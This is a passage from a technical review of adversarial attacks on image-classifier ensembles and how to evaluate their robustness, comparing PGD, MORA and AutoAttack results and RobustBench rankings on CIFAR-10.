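The other cause is the averaging itself. *TREND* (2020) found that one member can dominate the average gradient of an ensemble. Averaging the members' gradient directions instead made attacks up to 1.56 times as successful. The MORA attack of Yu and colleagues recalculates the members' weights at every step. Each weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with that member's margin, and it drops to zero once the member is wrong. The attack therefore concentrates on the members whose errors would do most to change the vote.

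Yu and colleagues tried it on three-member DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training, at a limit of 0.03:

| Voting rule | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voting | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| Logit averaging | 44.69% | 42.70% | 42.63% |
| Majority voting | 55.35% | 39.97% | 38.24% |

Majority voting looks like the most robust of the three by more than 10 points under PGD, but MORA shows that it is the least robust by more than 4. So the earlier report that majority voting withstands attacks better than summed logits may well have resulted from the choice of attack.

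For soft voting, the accuracy measured under PGD was only about 2 points too high. The error is much larger without adversarial training. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, an eight-member soft-voting ensemble trained with GAL, a method that pushes members' gradients apart, had 53.4% accuracy under PGD, 37.5% under AutoAttack and 27.4% under MORA.

### Ensembles that failed under stronger attacks

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and tested three combinations with attacks designed for them:

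- Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they differ too much. The combination was not much harder to fool than its stronger part, the colour reduction.
- The second was an ensemble of specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. Christian Gagné, a co-author of the later output-code study, had helped to develop it.
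- The third joined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples. Fooling all three took hardly more distortion than fooling the best one alone.

Warren He and colleagues noticed that their adversarial examples often transferred from one defence to another, which may be why combining the defences added so little robustness.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Three of the thirteen were ensembles. The output-code ensemble had a reported accuracy of 57.4% at a limit of 0.031, but its paper also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. The second figure was a warning sign, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey square, and no classifier of ten equally common classes can then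 keep more than 10% accuracy.

The figure resulted from the code, which passed each member's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, a numerically very unstable sequence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, used five random starting points and kept any perturbation that worked at any step. These changes reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

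Breaking the ADP ensemble took less ingenuity. Its reported accuracy of 48% at a perturbation limit of 0.01 came from an attack with ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind lowered it to zero. The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% under 100 steps of PGD on the averaged probabilities, even though the attack's loss doesn't match a majority vote.

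These results don't show that adversarially trained ensembles are equally fragile. Adversarial training is the one common defence that has repeatedly held up, usually losing a few points to a better attack instead of collapsing. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that some defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist a stronger attack. This could have affected the output-code comparison, because the decoder may have weakened the shared attack during training.

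### Checks on an attack

Philippon and Gagné applied several of these lessons to their ensembles without adversarial training. The figures are accuracies under 200 steps of PGD:

| Attack | 16-bit output code | 64-bit output code | Soft vote of 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, final perturbation | 41.1% | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| Cross-entropy, last successful perturbation | 26.4% | 34.0% | 0.4% |
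| Margin loss, last successful perturbation | 26.6% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Cross-entropy, last successful, saturating step removed | 27.7% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Margin loss, last successful, saturating step removed | 27.5% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

Keeping the last successful perturbation makes a difference of almost 15 points for the 16-bit code. PGD often finds a perturbation that works and then moves away from it, perhaps because each step is a third of the maximum perturbation size. For the 64-bit code, the margin loss matters more.

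Removing the softmax from each member can make the attack much weaker, as in the case where accuracy stays at 61.3%. The summed logits of 16 networks are probably so large that the cross-entropy saturates instead. The margin loss avoids this problem and reduces accuracy to zero. No single setting is best in every column, so a careful evaluator runs the attack with several settings and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails.

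Two other simple checks are to add attack steps until accuracy stops falling and to raise the limit on perturbation size until accuracy should reach zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used the second check on a ResNet-20 and reported 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with no effective limit, a clear sign of hidden gradients. Philippon and Gagné's ensembles without adversarial training passed the second check, with accuracy falling to about 0% at a limit of 0.08. Passing is only mildly reassuring, because an attack that finds large perturbations can still miss small ones.

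A white-box attack should also reduce accuracy at least as much as perturbations borrowed from other networks, since a white-box attacker could use those too. In the experiment of Grefenstette and colleagues, the pair without adversarial training had 22% accuracy under borrowed perturbations, so the 38% measured under 20 steps of PGD must overestimate its robustness to white-box attacks. The jointly trained pair had 85% accuracy under borrowed perturbations and 52% under PGD, which is the expected order.

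Croce and Hein packaged several checks as AutoAttack, so that researchers don't have to tune an attack themselves. It has four parts:

1. A version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the size limit, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point so far.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
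3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradient.

The loss in the second part builds on this one, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits can't hide the gradient as they do with cross-entropy.

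AutoAttack works well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one such Wide ResNet had 51.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 48.2% under AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered accuracy less than 1 point further than AutoAttack did on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks.

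AutoAttack can still fail badly on an unusual design. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 10.9% under their own attacks. The combining rule, which keeps the third-highest score for each class, obscured the gradient, so they computed perturbations against a copy that averaged the scores instead and applied them to the real defence. They strengthened the attack further by averaging gradients over the random noise, using a margin loss and running more steps.

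The evaluation used only 100 images, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 50 points. Attacks can also be wrong. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found a bug in the first version of the evaluation that produced larger perturbations than allowed.

### The two main comparisons

Philippon and Gagné tested their adversarially trained ensembles with only two versions of PGD, both run through the decoder, so the evidence is thinner than for their ensembles without adversarial training. They report no results with the tanh removed, with larger limits, or with separate attacks aimed at each wrong class. Such separate attacks helped reduce the earlier output-code ensemble's accuracy from under 20% to under 5%, so the true accuracies here could be noticeably lower. The conclusion would change only if the ensemble with member-specific training lost about 7 points more than the other.

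The 7.4-point gap between the two-step results, 41.6% and 34.2%, is unlikely to be due to chance. A share p measured on n images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.1 points for each result. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.5 points, and the gap is almost five times that.

Philippon and Gagné don't report how much their results vary between training runs. For comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.2 points over four runs of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. It also describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard, so a single run can occasionally be misleading.

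The other output-code results make such an accident less likely. The scores of the three ensembles trained on shared perturbations differ by no more than sampling error would produce, and both ensembles trained on member-specific perturbations scored at least 5 points higher than any of those three.

Chance matters even less in the study by Grefenstette and colleagues, which used three training runs and the full test set. Its weak point is the attack, because the study dates from 2018, two years before AutoAttack, and did not run its strongest attacks on the two pairs in its main comparison. Both pairs use soft voting and adversarial training, and Yu and colleagues found that PGD overestimates the robust accuracy of such ensembles by about 2 points. An error of that size would matter little to the comparison if it were similar for both pairs.

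### Testing with the attack used in training

The error in measured robustness may differ between the two training methods, because the test attack resembles the one used in ensemble-level training. Both use PGD against the combined output, though the test runs it for more steps. Member-specific training does not include that attack.

Part of this advantage is legitimate, since a real attacker also wants to change the combined output. But the advantage biases the measurement if the ensemble has learned to resist one search procedure and not the perturbations another would find.

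In the study by Grefenstette and colleagues, the bias would favour the jointly trained pair, so its true lead may be smaller than the 5 or 6 points measured. In Philippon and Gagné's study, the bias would work against member-specific training, which came out ahead anyway and may have a larger lead than measured.

Bui and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the size of the bias. Under PGD, their separately trained ensembles led the jointly trained ones by 3.7 points with either two or three members. Under AutoAttack, the lead was 4.2 points with two members and 6.0 with three, so the jointly trained ensembles lost 0.5 and 2.3 points more when the attack changed. The AutoAttack test used only 1,000 images, so the sampling error on each lead is about 2 points and the bias could be zero. A bias of 2 points would reduce Grefenstette and colleagues' gap but not remove it.

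The output-code results show no sign of such a bias. If the ensemble trained on shared perturbations had learned to resist only the cross-entropy attack, the margin attack should have lowered its accuracy more. Its accuracy was slightly higher under the margin attack (35.4%) than under the cross-entropy attack (34.2%). This is a weak test, because both attacks pass through the same decoder.

The decoder could also introduce a bias in the other direction. Members that train on their own perturbations have to give the right answer by a wide margin even under direct attack, so their outputs on milder perturbations may be large. The tanh is nearly flat at large values, so the test attack would have little gradient to follow. Repeating the test without the tanh, using a margin loss and targeting all nine wrong classes, would show whether this happens. It needs no new training if the networks still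 exist.

### The best results now

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, measures accuracy under AutoAttack and records a lower figure when someone finds a better attack. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at a perturbation limit of 8/255 was a single Wide ResNet trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The second entry would rank first under AutoAttack alone, with 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

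*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a model with random components and no adversarial training. This isn't directly comparable with the ranking because the paper measured it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages each gradient over 20 random draws. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used up to 100 draws against the randomised model they attacked and also had to replace its combining rule. That is a reason to wait for an attack designed for the 2026 model before relying on its result.

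Three entries in the ranking are labelled "ensemble". The one in 71st place uses three networks and has 51.56% accuracy under attack. The other two, in sixth and eighth place with 69.71% and 68.06%, each combine a robust Wide ResNet with a second network, mainly to improve accuracy on clean images, which is about 95.2% for both. The fifth-place entry, a single Wide ResNet of the same size, is slightly more robust at 70.69% but has a lower clean accuracy of 93.25%.

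So the robustness of the best entries doesn't come from a vote among adversarially trained members. More data and larger networks have brought much bigger gains than any choice of perturbations in the ensemble studies. A single Wide ResNet, about the size of one member of Grefenstette and colleagues' ensemble, keeps 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after training with 20 million synthetic images. Their jointly trained pair kept 52% under a weaker test. Neither of the two main comparisons used such data, so we don't know whether a gap of 5 or 7 points would remain with members that strong.
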